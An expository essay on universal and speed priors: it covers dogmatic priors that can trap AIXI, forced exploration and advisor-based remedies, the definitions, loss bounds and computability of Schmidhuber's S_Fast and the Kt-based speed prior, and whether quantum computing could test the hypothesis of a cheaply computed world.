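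A referee of Neth's paper objected that the agent might use the approximations only to estimate its real probabilities, which are given by a Solomonoff prior it cannot calculate, much as a person may use a rounded value of π. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can hold an incomputable prior, since a computable one could equally account for everything the agent represents and does.

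The dilemma shows only that convergence can fail. Two computable priors that put positive weight on exactly the same list of environments will still converge with probability 1 if the true environment is on the list. These priors are not universal, but many users of statistics never expected universality. Even for exact Solomonoff priors, the convergence reply helps little in the short run, because we cannot tell from it how many emeralds one must see before "green" overtakes "grue".

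### Agents that never test their fears

A predictor that favours a false hypothesis eventually makes a forecast that fails, but an agent may avoid testing such a forecast because its own actions determine which forecasts it gets to check. Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that Hutter's agent AIXI is sometimes suboptimal for this sort of reason. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) went further and showed that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

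They call their main construction a dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing". Now define a hell environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture for as long as the agent obeys the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first disobedient action. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, let the new prior be

ξ′ = 1/2 × hell environment + 1/200 × ordinary mixture

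This is still a universal prior, because it gives the ordinary mixture, and through it every environment, a positive weight. The hell environment starts at odds of 100 to 1 over the ordinary mixture. While the agent obeys, both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so the odds never change. Disobedience brings zero reward with probability 100/101, and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys if the expected value of obedience is above 0.01, even if the real environment would give a reward of 1 forever after a single disobedient action.

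This reasoning is consistent with Bayes' rule. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about the actions it avoids. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, while random guessing would get half right. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem because later rewards don't affect its choices.

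Another of their constructions makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. Suppose only rewards in the first m steps count. The machine reads m random bits before the rest of its program. It flips the agent's kth action if the kth bit is 1, then passes the action to the environment. Whatever the agent does, the environment receives a random sequence of actions, so every policy has the same expected reward.

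One safeguard is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. This would exclude the indifferent agent's machine if m is large, because a program for the standard machine would need m extra bits there. It would not exclude the machine for the dogmatic prior above. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, that machine can interpret the standard one's programs with only about 7 extra bits, and the interpreter in the other direction is short if the policy has a short description, as "do nothing" does. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

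These results also weaken the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, which is true if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that if the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest.

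AIXI is also Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any two policies that act differently at some point, some computable environment rewards the first for its choice there and punishes the second.

More recent theories of universal agents still depend on the prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy for given prior weights. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, observes that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in a wide range of environments.

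*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) changes the agent more radically. Its agents start from a Solomonoff prior over whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. When these agents interact, they converge to a state in which each agent's policy is approximately a best response to its own beliefs. This is a substantive result about cooperation and competition, but it offers little protection against dogmatism, because an agent that obeys a rule out of an untested fear is also responding well to its beliefs.

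### Forced exploration and a learning phase

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start collecting reward early, when it must rely mostly on its prior, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct the prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum on every reference machine. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best possible performance from its present position, so an agent in an inescapable trap, where no action makes any difference, meets it easily.

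Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed another remedy in the discussion of *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong about dogmatic priors. Kosoy thinks there is no correct prior, and suggests beginning with a "pure learning" phase in which a human operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try actions it would avoid. One forced act of disobedience is enough to overcome the dogmatic prior above. In the hell environment, every reward after that act would be zero, so the first positive reward rules that environment out and reduces its probability from 99 per cent to zero.

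It is hard to know how long the forced exploration must last. A slightly different prior could predict hell only for disobedience after day 1,000, and 1,000 days of exploration would then provide no evidence against it. For any length the operator chooses, some universal prior makes it too short. Kosoy accepts that a ridiculous prior would need a ridiculously long phase. The designer therefore still has to tell reasonable universal priors from ridiculous ones, although a reasonable prior no longer has to be exactly right.

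Some errors are also too dangerous to correct by demonstration. Suppose the prior gives a large weight to an environment just like ours, except that the agent receives an enormous reward if it destroys the power grid. When an agent wrongly fears an action that the operator knows is harmless, the operator can correct the error by making the agent try it. But to show the agent that destroying the grid brings no such reward, the operator would have to destroy the grid.

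Kosoy's later *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the fixed phase with an advisor whom the agent can ask to choose an action at any time. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, which the agent does not. Kosoy proves a performance guarantee for this arrangement in a very general class of environments. The agent can avoid discovering every danger by trial only because the advisor already knows where the dangers are.

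## Speed priors: definitions and proved properties

No choice of reference machine makes M computable, because M gives slow programs the same weight as fast ones of equal length. Speed priors give programs less weight for longer running time as well as for greater length. The trade-off they use between the two comes from a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973.

### Levin search and Kt cost

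Levin's method applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program p a share of the time proportional to 2^−|p|, and checks whatever they print. Suppose some 20-bit program finds the factors in a thousand steps. It gets about one step in every million, so the search succeeds after about a billion steps, plus the time spent on checking.

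*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) states that, in general, Levin search takes at most 2^L times as long as the best program for the problem, where L is that program's length in bits. This factor stays the same however large the number to be factored is, so in the long run no method beats Levin search by more than a constant factor. But the factor is enormous for most useful programs, reaching 2^1000 if the best program has 1,000 bits.

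In this search, one more bit of length halves a program's share of the time, which delays success exactly as much as a doubling of its running time would. That suggests a single price for both:

Kt cost = |p| + log2 t

where t is the number of steps that p takes to print the string in question. The lowest Kt cost of any program for x is the Levin complexity of x, or Kt(x). Unlike K(x), it is computable. A program with a Kt cost of at most k has at most k bits and finishes within 2^k steps, so we can run every candidate for that long and see which ones print x. Levin states in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), the latest version of a paper from 1984, that trying candidate solutions in order of increasing Kt is the fastest way to solve any search problem, to within a constant factor.

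### FAST and GUESS

Schmidhuber removed the solution-checking step from Levin search and kept its rule for dividing time among programs. The resulting algorithm, FAST, computes every computable string. In phase i, it runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps and records the output. Each phase starts from scratch.

| Phase | Each of the 2 one-bit programs | Each of the 4 two-bit programs | Each of the 8 three-bit programs | Total steps |
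|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 steps | 1 step | – | 8 |
| 3 | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step | 24 |

Phase i takes i × 2^i steps in total. Each new phase doubles every program's time and adds programs one bit longer. A program p that needs t steps to print x first succeeds in the earliest phase i where 2^(i−|p|) is at least t, so i is the program's Kt value, |p| + log₂ t, rounded up.

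Schmidhuber compares FAST with a simpler method that runs the first program on a list every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. That method also prints each string as quickly as its fastest program, up to a constant factor, but the factor depends on the program's place on the list. On a list ordered from short to long, a 30-bit program comes more than a billion places down, so it would get less than one step in 2^1,000,000,000, compared with one step in i × 2^30 in phase i of FAST.

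A randomised version of FAST, called GUESS, turns this allocation of time into a prior:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps.
2. Run the reference machine. Whenever it asks for an input bit, toss the coin to supply one, and halve the budget.
3. Stop when the number of steps taken exceeds the budget.

Schmidhuber's speed prior, S_Fast, is the probability that the output of GUESS begins with x. In terms of the phases of FAST,

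S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−i × (the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that print x in phase i)

with the outer sum running over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A particular program p prints x only if the tosses for the input tape spell out p and the machine has enough steps left to run it. The tosses spell out p with probability 2^(−|p|). By then the machine has halved its budget |p| times and has 2^(i−|p|) steps left, exactly p's allowance in phase i of FAST. If p needs t steps, the first series must therefore have lasted at least |p| + log2 t tosses, which has probability about 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 2^(−2|p|)/t. A program's length counts twice because a longer program is less likely to come up and also gets less time if it does.

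Every run of GUESS stops, but the average running time is infinite. A budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^−i, so each of the infinitely many possible budgets adds one step to the average budget. A short program that never stops uses its whole budget, and halving that budget a few times still leaves the average infinite.

### Two speed priors that disagree

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that charges for length only once. Each program's weight is simply 2 to the power of minus its Kt cost:

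S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x)

where t(p, x) is the time p takes to print x, and the sum runs over the same minimal programs as in M. They also proved that S_Fast(x) equals Σ 2^−2|p| / t(p, x) up to a constant factor, which makes the two easy to compare.

Suppose two programs print the same string. Program A is 30 bits long and takes 2^50 steps, and program B is 60 bits long and takes 2^10. At a billion steps a second, A takes about 13 days and B about a microsecond.

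| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^−30 | 2^−60 | A, by 2^30 |
| S_Kt | 2^−80 | 2^−70 | B, by 2^10 |
| S_Fast | 2^−110 | 2^−130 | A, by 2^20 |

B is 30 bits longer than A and 2^40 times as fast. S_Kt gives a longer program more weight if it more than doubles the speed for each extra bit, which for 30 bits means a factor of more than 2^30, so B gets more weight than A. Under S_Fast the speed has to more than quadruple for each extra bit, a factor of more than 2^60, so A gets more weight. The two speed priors can therefore rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. S_Fast gives A more weight even though FAST, after which it is named, reaches B in phase 70 and A only in phase 80.

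The choice of reference machine has a second effect under a speed prior, because machines differ in speed as well as in the programs they need. Filan and colleagues assume that the reference machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that t steps become at most some fixed power of t. If the interpreter has c bits and the simulation squares the running time, a program that had weight 2^−|p|/t on the old machine is guaranteed only 2^−(|p|+c)/t² on the new one. The interpreter's length reduces the weight by a constant factor, as it does for M, while the slowdown reduces it by a factor that grows with t.

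### How much weight slow strings can have

Schmidhuber designed S_Fast to satisfy a postulate, that the total prior probability of all strings which cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t. The reasons for believing this about our own world are a separate matter. That the priors have the property, at least as an upper limit, is a theorem, and Filan and colleagues give a short proof for S_Kt:

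1. Take the strings that no program can print within t steps. If a string is on this list, so are all its continuations, so it is enough to add up the weights of the shortest ones, those whose every shorter beginning some program can print in time.
2. None of these shortest strings is the beginning of another. Since a monotone machine never takes back its output, none of their minimal programs is the beginning of another either. By Kraft's inequality, the values 2^−|p| for all these programs add up to at most 1.
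3. Each of the programs takes more than t steps, so S_Kt divides each value by more than t. The total weight is therefore at most 1/t.

Thus, the strings that take more than a trillion steps to compute receive at most a trillionth of the prior in total. The same limit holds for S_Fast up to a constant factor, because its weights are even smaller. M, which ignores running time, has no such limit.

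The limit also applies to strings that are easy to compute. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so S_Kt gives every string of n bits a weight of at most 1/n, even a string of n zeros. The environment "0s forever" gives that string a probability of 1. S_Kt therefore does not dominate this environment, because 1/n eventually drops below any fixed positive fraction. It is not a universal prior in the strict sense for any class that includes such environments. It has a weaker form of dominance, in which its weight may be smaller than the true environment's probability by a factor that grows like a power of n.

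### Why only the fastest programs matter in the long run

Suppose a program p prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, and let g(n) be any time limit that grows faster than f(n). Programs that take longer than g(n) have a combined weight of at most 1/g(n) under S_Kt, again by Kraft's inequality. The program p alone has a weight of at least 2^−|p|/f(n). The slow programs' weight relative to p's is therefore at most

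2^|p| × f(n)/g(n)

and this goes to zero as n grows. Schmidhuber had already proved the same for S_Fast. According to Filan and colleagues, these are the only two distributions they know of that have both this property and the 1/t property.

Under a speed prior, a faster program can need a great deal of data to outweigh a shorter, slower one. Suppose p has 100 bits and takes n² steps, while a rival program for the same sequence has 60 bits and takes n³ steps. Under M, the rival always weighs 2^40 times as much as p. Under S_Kt, the ratio is 2^40/n, so the rival's advantage is gone after 2^40 bits of data, about a trillion. Under S_Fast, the advantage lasts for 2^80 bits. To guarantee that p outweighs all programs taking n³ steps or more combined under S_Kt, the formula requires 2^100 bits.

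The relative weight of two programs affects a forecast only if they go on to print different bits. Schmidhuber concludes that, after a long observation, the best forecast is the continuation that gives the whole string the lowest Levin complexity.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) finds a related kind of conservatism in the speed prior. If data come from this prior and a search for shorter descriptions of them has stalled, the probability of further progress is approximately zero, the lowest among the three priors the paper compares. An agent that trusted the speed prior would therefore treat the best compression found so far as final.

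### Loss bounds

The argument that limited M's errors also works for S_Kt once the program's weight is divided by its running time. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence and takes n² steps to print the first n bits. Printing a million bits takes 10^12 steps, or about 2^40, so S_Kt gives the observed string a weight of at least 2^−100 / 2^40 = 2^−140. Each error still at least halves the remaining weight, so S_Kt makes at most about 140 errors in the million bits. The limit was 100 for M, and it is about 240 for S_Fast because the program's length counts twice.

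The limit on errors for S_Kt keeps growing slowly as the sequence gets longer. If a program takes n² steps to output n bits, each doubling of the sequence's length quadruples the number of steps and raises the limit by two errors. After a billion bits, the limit is about 160 errors.

If the program instead takes 2^n steps, the weight after a million bits may be as low as 2^−1,000,100. The calculation then gives a bound of 1,000,100 errors, which is useless because there are only a million predictions. The bound can still be useful when the running time grows faster than any polynomial. If a 100-bit program takes 2^√n steps, S_Kt makes at most about 1,100 errors on its first million bits.

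These bounds are probably looser than necessary. S_Kt loses weight with every bit, even when all its predictions are right, because longer strings take longer to print. The calculation counts that loss as prediction error. Filan and colleagues leave open whether tighter bounds are possible.

For random environments, they prove a bound that covers every environment whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. This means that a program can calculate the probability of any string, to within a constant factor, in a time that grows no faster than some power of the string's length. Let L be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, when each prediction can lose at most one unit. The extra loss from relying on S_Kt is then at most

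2D + 2√(L × D)

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of predictions. If D is 100 and the informed predictor expects to make 10,000 errors, S_Kt makes at most 2,200 more on average. For M, D would be bounded by a constant. In both cases the numbers depend on the environment, so an environment with a long description or a slow program can have a large D.

The proof reuses Schmidhuber's interval construction, which assigns each string a piece of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals the string's probability. A decoder reads a binary fraction bit by bit and prints a string as soon as the bits read so far determine which piece the fraction falls in. A string with probability 2^−k has a program of at most about k + 2 bits on this decoder, which runs in polynomial time because it estimates only two probabilities per printed bit. S_Kt therefore gives every string of length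 n at least its true probability divided by some power of n, apart from a correction for very improbable strings that does not affect the result. Taking logarithms turns the power of n into a multiple of log n.

The same proof fails for S_Fast. The decoder's program still has about k + 2 bits, but S_Fast counts each bit twice, so the guaranteed weight is roughly the square of the true probability. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the true probability of the record is 2^−1000 and the guaranteed weight is about 2^−2000. The resulting bound allows an extra loss of one bit per toss, which is no better than the trivial bound.

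Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast predicts badly in random environments, but nobody seems to have settled the question. If its weights are close to the squares of the true probabilities, S_Fast would give odds of 81 to 1 for a coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten, when the right odds are 9 to 1. It would still predict a 1 every time, which is the best strategy if only errors count. But its odds would mislead an agent deciding whether to risk 20 units to gain one by betting that the next toss will be a 1.

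Before this work, the only loss bounds for S_Fast covered data drawn from a prior much like S_Fast. *The New AI* gives such a bound for data that satisfy the postulate but come from an inefficient program or an unfamiliar computer.

### How long the priors take to compute

Speed priors are computable, which was one of Schmidhuber's reasons for proposing S_Fast. Filan and colleagues worked out how much time it takes to approximate them to within any chosen percentage:

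| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| Both continuations of a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | polynomial time | exponential time |
| Polynomial time for every string | impossible | impossible |

One can approximate a speed prior by running the phases of FAST and adding up their contributions until the remaining ones are too small to matter. For S_Fast, the contributions after phase k total at most 2^−k. Every n-bit string x has a program that copies it out, so S_Fast(x) cannot be much below 2^−2n, and slightly more than 2n phases are enough. For a 20-bit string, that means at least 2^40 steps, about a trillion.

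S_Kt is harder because of long programs that run quickly. After k phases, the method has not tried any program longer than k bits. Each such program takes at least k steps to read its own input, but there are so many that together they might contribute up to about 1/k. To make 1/k small compared with 2^−n, the method has to run about 2^n phases. For a 20-bit string, that is about a million phases and more than 2^1,000,000 steps. These are upper bounds, far above the known lower bounds, and a cleverer method might be much faster.

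If a sequence has a fast program, FAST finds it early, and the total weight is then large enough to stop. A forecast also requires the weight of the wrong continuation, which has a reasonably fast program too, one that runs the sequence's program for n bits and then prints the opposite bit. S_Fast can therefore forecast such a sequence in time polynomial in n, without knowing the program in advance. But if the program has 100 bits, the number of steps includes a factor of 2^200, or more than 10^60, so no computer could forecast even the first bit.

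### Why neither prior is computable in polynomial time

The proof uses an adversarial sequence, much as Putnam's argument did against computable predictors. Let S be either prior, and suppose some polynomial-time program approximates S(x) to within 10 per cent for every string x.

1. Build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, use the program to estimate the weights of both continuations, and write down the bit with the lower estimate. If the estimates are equal, write 1.
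2. Each step takes polynomial time, so the whole construction is itself a polynomial-time program for the sequence. Call its length c bits.
3. Because the estimates are accurate to within 10 per cent, the bit written down has at most 55 per cent of the true weight at each step. After n bits, S has fallen to at most 0.55^n.
4. But a polynomial-time program of c bits prints the sequence, so its weight is at least 2^−c (or 2^−2c for S_Fast) divided by some power of n.

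The last two statements contradict each other once n is large enough, because 0.55^n shrinks faster than one over any power of n, so no such approximation can exist. A predictor based on such an approximation would get every bit wrong on a sequence where it should make only logarithmically many errors.

Filan and colleagues point out that M and the speed priors each succeed on a certain class of computations and therefore lie outside that class.

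The same construction works against S_Fast if we allow more time. S_Fast is computable in exponential time, so a program can write down the adversarial sequence against it in exponential time. A predictor that uses the approximation to S_Fast gets every bit of this sequence wrong, while M makes no more errors than the program has bits. S_Fast therefore fails at some exponential running time, so the useless bound for programs that take 2^n steps is not just the result of a weak proof.

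The same argument doesn't show that Levin complexity is hard to compute, even though S_Kt is built from Kt costs. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) still lists whether Kt can be computed in polynomial time as a longstanding open problem. The argument doesn't carry over because of step 3, which relies on the fact that the two continuations of a string must share its weight under S_Kt, so always taking the lighter one drives the weight down. But both continuations can have nearly the same Kt as the string itself, so an adversary who always picks the one with the higher Kt may make little progress.

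### Fixing the time limit in advance

Even if no polynomial-time predictor can cover all polynomial-time environments, one can still cover some of them. Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, studied environments with a sufficiently simple generating mechanism. The designer sets limits in advance on the time needed to calculate the probability of an n-bit string and on how many bits of program the calculation may read. The program can be infinitely long, provided the calculation reads only a small part of it for any given string. If the time limit is polynomial, the reading limit is logarithmic, and both are easy to compute, a single polynomial-time predictor does well in all environments within the limits.

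The drawback is that the designer has to choose the limits without knowing the environment. A predictor built for a time limit of n³ has no guarantee if the true environment needs n⁴. Filan and colleagues regard this choice as arbitrary and present S_Kt as the more general method, since it covers every polynomial with no limit chosen beforehand. But the adversarial argument shows that any predictor that covers every polynomial must itself take more than polynomial time. The best known method for S_Kt takes vastly more, while Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time on every input.

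### Prediction and cryptography

Cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that a fast predictor could handle nearly everything except contrived adversarial sequences. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits that no fast method can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the generator and a 256-bit key together make a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps. S_Kt makes at most about 1,040 errors on the first million bits of output. A fast predictor that did noticeably better than chance could be used to distinguish the output from coin tosses.

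Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An older result shows that fast universal extrapolation is impossible exactly when one-way functions exist. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a fixed polynomial time, is hard to compute for a noticeable fraction of strings. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most cryptography in use today would be insecure without them.

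*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a theorem of Hirahara and Nanashima that uses a relative of the speed priors. This relative, Q_t, is the distribution of what the reference machine prints within t steps when its input is random bits. Like Vovk's method, it has a time limit chosen in advance. The theorem assumes that a fast randomised algorithm can tell strings with short, fast programs from strings with no short program at all. Under that assumption, a polynomial-time predictor can forecast most positions in the output of any randomised s-bit program that runs within time t.

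Forecasting with Q_t by conditioning on everything observed so far can take time exponential in s, even with the best general method. This time depends on how much longer the past's description becomes when programs have only t steps instead of unlimited time. Hirahara and Nanashima avoid the problem by dividing the past into blocks. They condition only on the bits of the current block and give the machine the earlier blocks as extra input that doesn't count toward the description length. For most blocks, the difference in description length is then only a small multiple of log t, so time exponential in that difference is polynomial in t.

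The simplest version of the proof allows the predictor to fail at a fixed fraction of positions. The predictor then needs roughly as much data as Solomonoff's, an amount proportional to s. The full theorem requires much more data, and Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem. They also accept that learning problems this general are intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures are true, so the theorem's assumption is probably false. The same techniques may still work for narrower classes of environments.

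*Learning with Simulators* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty because its method needs only approximate samples from a time-bounded universal distribution. The paper explains that an efficient way to calculate the probabilities of particular strings under such a distribution would, roughly speaking, rule out one-way functions. Sampling takes little computation, since it only requires putting coin tosses on the input tape and running the machine until its time is up.

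## Whether an agent should expect a world that is cheap to compute

An agent might give slow programs little weight because of its own limits, since it has no time to run them. It might also do so because of a belief about the world, that worlds which take long to compute are less likely to exist.

An agent might ignore slow hypotheses because it lacks the time to compute them or because it thinks slow worlds are rare, but the first reason doesn't support the second. A weather service leaves the eddies behind individual trees out of its models because including them would delay the forecast too long, not because it thinks the eddies don't exist. It widens its error margins to allow for what it left out, and it can leave out less when it buys a faster computer. An agent that ignores slow hypotheses for lack of time should likewise reserve some probability for hypotheses it cannot compute.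 If it instead thinks slow worlds are rare, it should assign them a low probability, and a faster computer would give it no reason to change that probability.

Schmidhuber appeals to both reasons. In *The New AI*, he objects that nobody can compute M in practice, which is a point about limited computing resources. He also argues separately that our world probably takes little computation to produce.

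### The Great Programmer

The argument has three premises:

1. Some computer is running a program that produces our world.
2. That computer, the host, has limited resources.
3. The chance that the host spends more than n steps on a world falls as 1/n.

The first premise comes from Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer who suggested in 1969 that the universe is a computation on a grid of simple processors. The premise is stronger than Solomonoff's assumption, which requires only that probabilities be computable and so allows truly random events. *The New AI* assumes that a program determines every event, and defends this by arguing that no physical evidence, including evidence from quantum physics, counts against it.

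Even if that is right, a program that could produce the world need not be running anywhere. We can calculate the path of a thrown stone, but the stone would follow that path without the calculation. If nothing runs the world's program, the program uses no computing time, and we have no reason to expect worlds that take a long time to compute to be rare.

Schmidhuber's reply starts from the idea that our universe is drawn from a prior. A draw needs true randomness, which he finds unsatisfactory because a random string has no compact explanation. He prefers to suppose that something runs all the programs, and anything that does so must take computing time into account. His reply assumes that the draw really took place, but if the prior only describes what an agent doesn't know, there was no draw to explain.

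Schmidhuber has changed his mind about the second premise. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he wrote that the Great Programmer, his name for whoever runs the programs, "does not worry about computation time". The inhabitants of a world need not worry either, since they cannot tell how many instructions the host executes for each of their moments. Three years later he assumed that the Great Programmer's computing resources were limited. He reasoned that in that position he would choose FAST, the quickest way of running everything. An observer inside one of the worlds knows that the host had enough resources to compute at least one copy of that observer, but not which phase FAST has reached, or whether the observer is an accidental by-product of a search for something else. Schmidhuber thinks such an observer should regard very late phases as very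 unlikely.

The known limits on computers come from the physics of our own world and may not apply to a host outside it. Both versions of the Great Programmer fit everything anyone has observed. If the budget is finite, sufficiently large budgets must be improbable, just as sufficiently long programs must be, but we don't know from this where the decline begins. A host limited to 2^1000 steps has a finite budget and could still run worlds that we would call absurdly slow.

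The third premise sets the rate of decline. Each phase of FAST costs about twice as much as the one before, and Schmidhuber makes it half as likely. His reason is that a programmer's willingness to invest in a search "tends to decrease with growing search costs". Many other rates fit that description, and they lead to very different penalties on a world that takes 2^100 steps:

| Chance of spending more than n steps | Penalty at 2^100 steps |
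|---|---|
| 1/n | 100 bits |
| 1/√n | 50 bits |
| 1/log2 n | about 7 bits |

In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber supports 1/n by observing that most of the data on a personal computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few files took hours and very few took days. This shows that longer computations are rarer, but it doesn't favour 1/n. A day is about 86 billion microseconds. If every file takes at least a microsecond and the chance that it takes longer than n microseconds is 1/n, a computer with a million files would almost certainly have none that took more than a day. With 1/√n it would have about three, which sounds more like "very few". In any case, the files on a computer depend on how long its owner was willing to wait and how much they would pay for electricity, and we have no such information about the host.

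The argument therefore gives a reason to consider a speed prior as a hypothesis about the world, but little reason to be confident in it. Its best feature is that it leads to predictions.

### What a cheap world would look like

One prediction is that the universe will not last much longer than it already has. The chance that it lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^−n. A universe 13.8 billion years old therefore has less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching 14 trillion years. Schmidhuber assumes that later moments take at least as much computation as earlier ones, so the bound could fail if the early universe required an unusually large amount. He accepts that nobody can verify the prediction.

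Anyone who had applied the same rule a million years after the Big Bang would have given the universe at most one chance in 13,800 of reaching its present age, a loss of nearly 14 bits. It is hard to count this loss against the rule, though, because nobody would be here to notice if the universe had ended early.

A second prediction is that nothing in nature is truly random. Schmidhuber expects a short, fast pseudorandom generator to determine when a free neutron decays, which physicists regard as unpredictable. The generator would perhaps relate the decays of widely separated neutrons. He expects similar hidden patterns in measurements on entangled particles, whose results are correlated even at a distance. The digits of π show that a short program can produce output that looks random.

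This prediction depends on which speed prior the agent uses. In GUESS, the procedure that defines S_Fast, every request for a random bit halves the remaining budget of steps. A world that uses n coin tosses therefore needs a starting budget of at least 2^n steps, which has a probability of about 2^−n. A generator with a 300-bit seed requests only those 300 bits, and can then produce any number of "random" events using only more time. S_Fast therefore gives overwhelmingly more weight to the generator. Under S_Kt, each random bit halves the weight of a particular sequence of tosses only once, and adding the weights of all the possible sequences cancels that reduction. The only remaining penalty on real randomness is for the time needed to copy the bits, so an agent that uses S_Kt has no strong reason to expect a generator behind beta decay.

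*The New AI* describes the prediction as verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within any time fixed in advance. Finding the generator would strongly confirm the prediction, but failing to find it would be much weaker evidence against it. Schmidhuber points out that the pattern in 1, 2, 3, …, 100 is obvious, but someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 may miss it. He also allows that the world's program might be built to hide its generator. Even without deliberate hiding, the generator might be as good as those used in cryptography. Decay data that pass every statistical test would then be almost equally probable under both hypotheses, so they would barely change the odds between them.

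*The New AI* also predicts that algorithms relying on truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well, and that large-scale quantum computers will not work well. The prediction about quantum computers is the easiest to test, because engineers are already trying to build them.

### Quantum computing as the test

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and describing the state of n qubits takes about 2^n numbers. No known method lets an ordinary computer simulate every n-qubit computation in far fewer than 2^n steps. Physicists knew of this difficulty before anyone tried to build such machines. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts that Richard Feynman and others drew attention to it in the early 1980s. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, and nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary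 computer.

If the host is an ordinary computer, a working 100-qubit machine could add about 2^100 steps to the computation that runs the world. Speed priors divide a program's weight by its running time, so the penalty would be about 100 bits. In his lecture, Schmidhuber makes an exception for machines that only simulate other quantum systems, which he thinks may work well. The reason for this exception is unclear, since Feynman found that simulating quantum systems takes so much computation.

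A hundred bits is not much evidence by laboratory standards. If the rival hypothesis does no better than coin tossing, a hundred correct yes-or-no predictions are enough, or about 190 results if noise makes each prediction only 90 per cent certain. The difficulty is working out what quantum mechanics predicts, which for a general 100-qubit computation takes the same 2^100 steps.

Factoring avoids this problem, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number with two prime factors, and a random guess has less than one chance in 2^1000 of being either one. A machine that returned the factors would provide about 1,000 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that its output is noise. The best ordinary methods would need roughly 2^110 steps, so the penalty on a world that produces the right answer is only about 110 bits.

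#### The machines of late 2026

No quantum computer can do this yet. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) estimates that breaking real codes will take billions of operations on a few thousand logical qubits (qubits protected by error correction). The generation now being built should have about 100 logical qubits and manage up to a million operations. Error rates are falling, and *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent on Quantinuum's Helios processor.

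Researchers have meanwhile used random circuit sampling. A quantum computer runs a randomly chosen sequence of operations and returns strings of bits, some of which are more probable than others under quantum mechanics. The task has almost no practical use, but it is about as hard for an ordinary computer as any task a small quantum computer can perform.

| Experiment | Qubits | Simulated on ordinary computers? |
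|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 | Yes |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), 2021 | 56 | Within reach |
| Google and USTC, later versions | 70 and 83 | No |
| Quantinuum | 56, then 98 | No |
| IBM, 2026, first circuit | 70 | Yes |
| IBM, 2026, revised circuit | 64 | No |
| BlueQubit on an IBM processor, 2026 | 78 | No |

Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the BlueQubit experiment on IBM's standard cloud service with no special calibration and reported it in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*.

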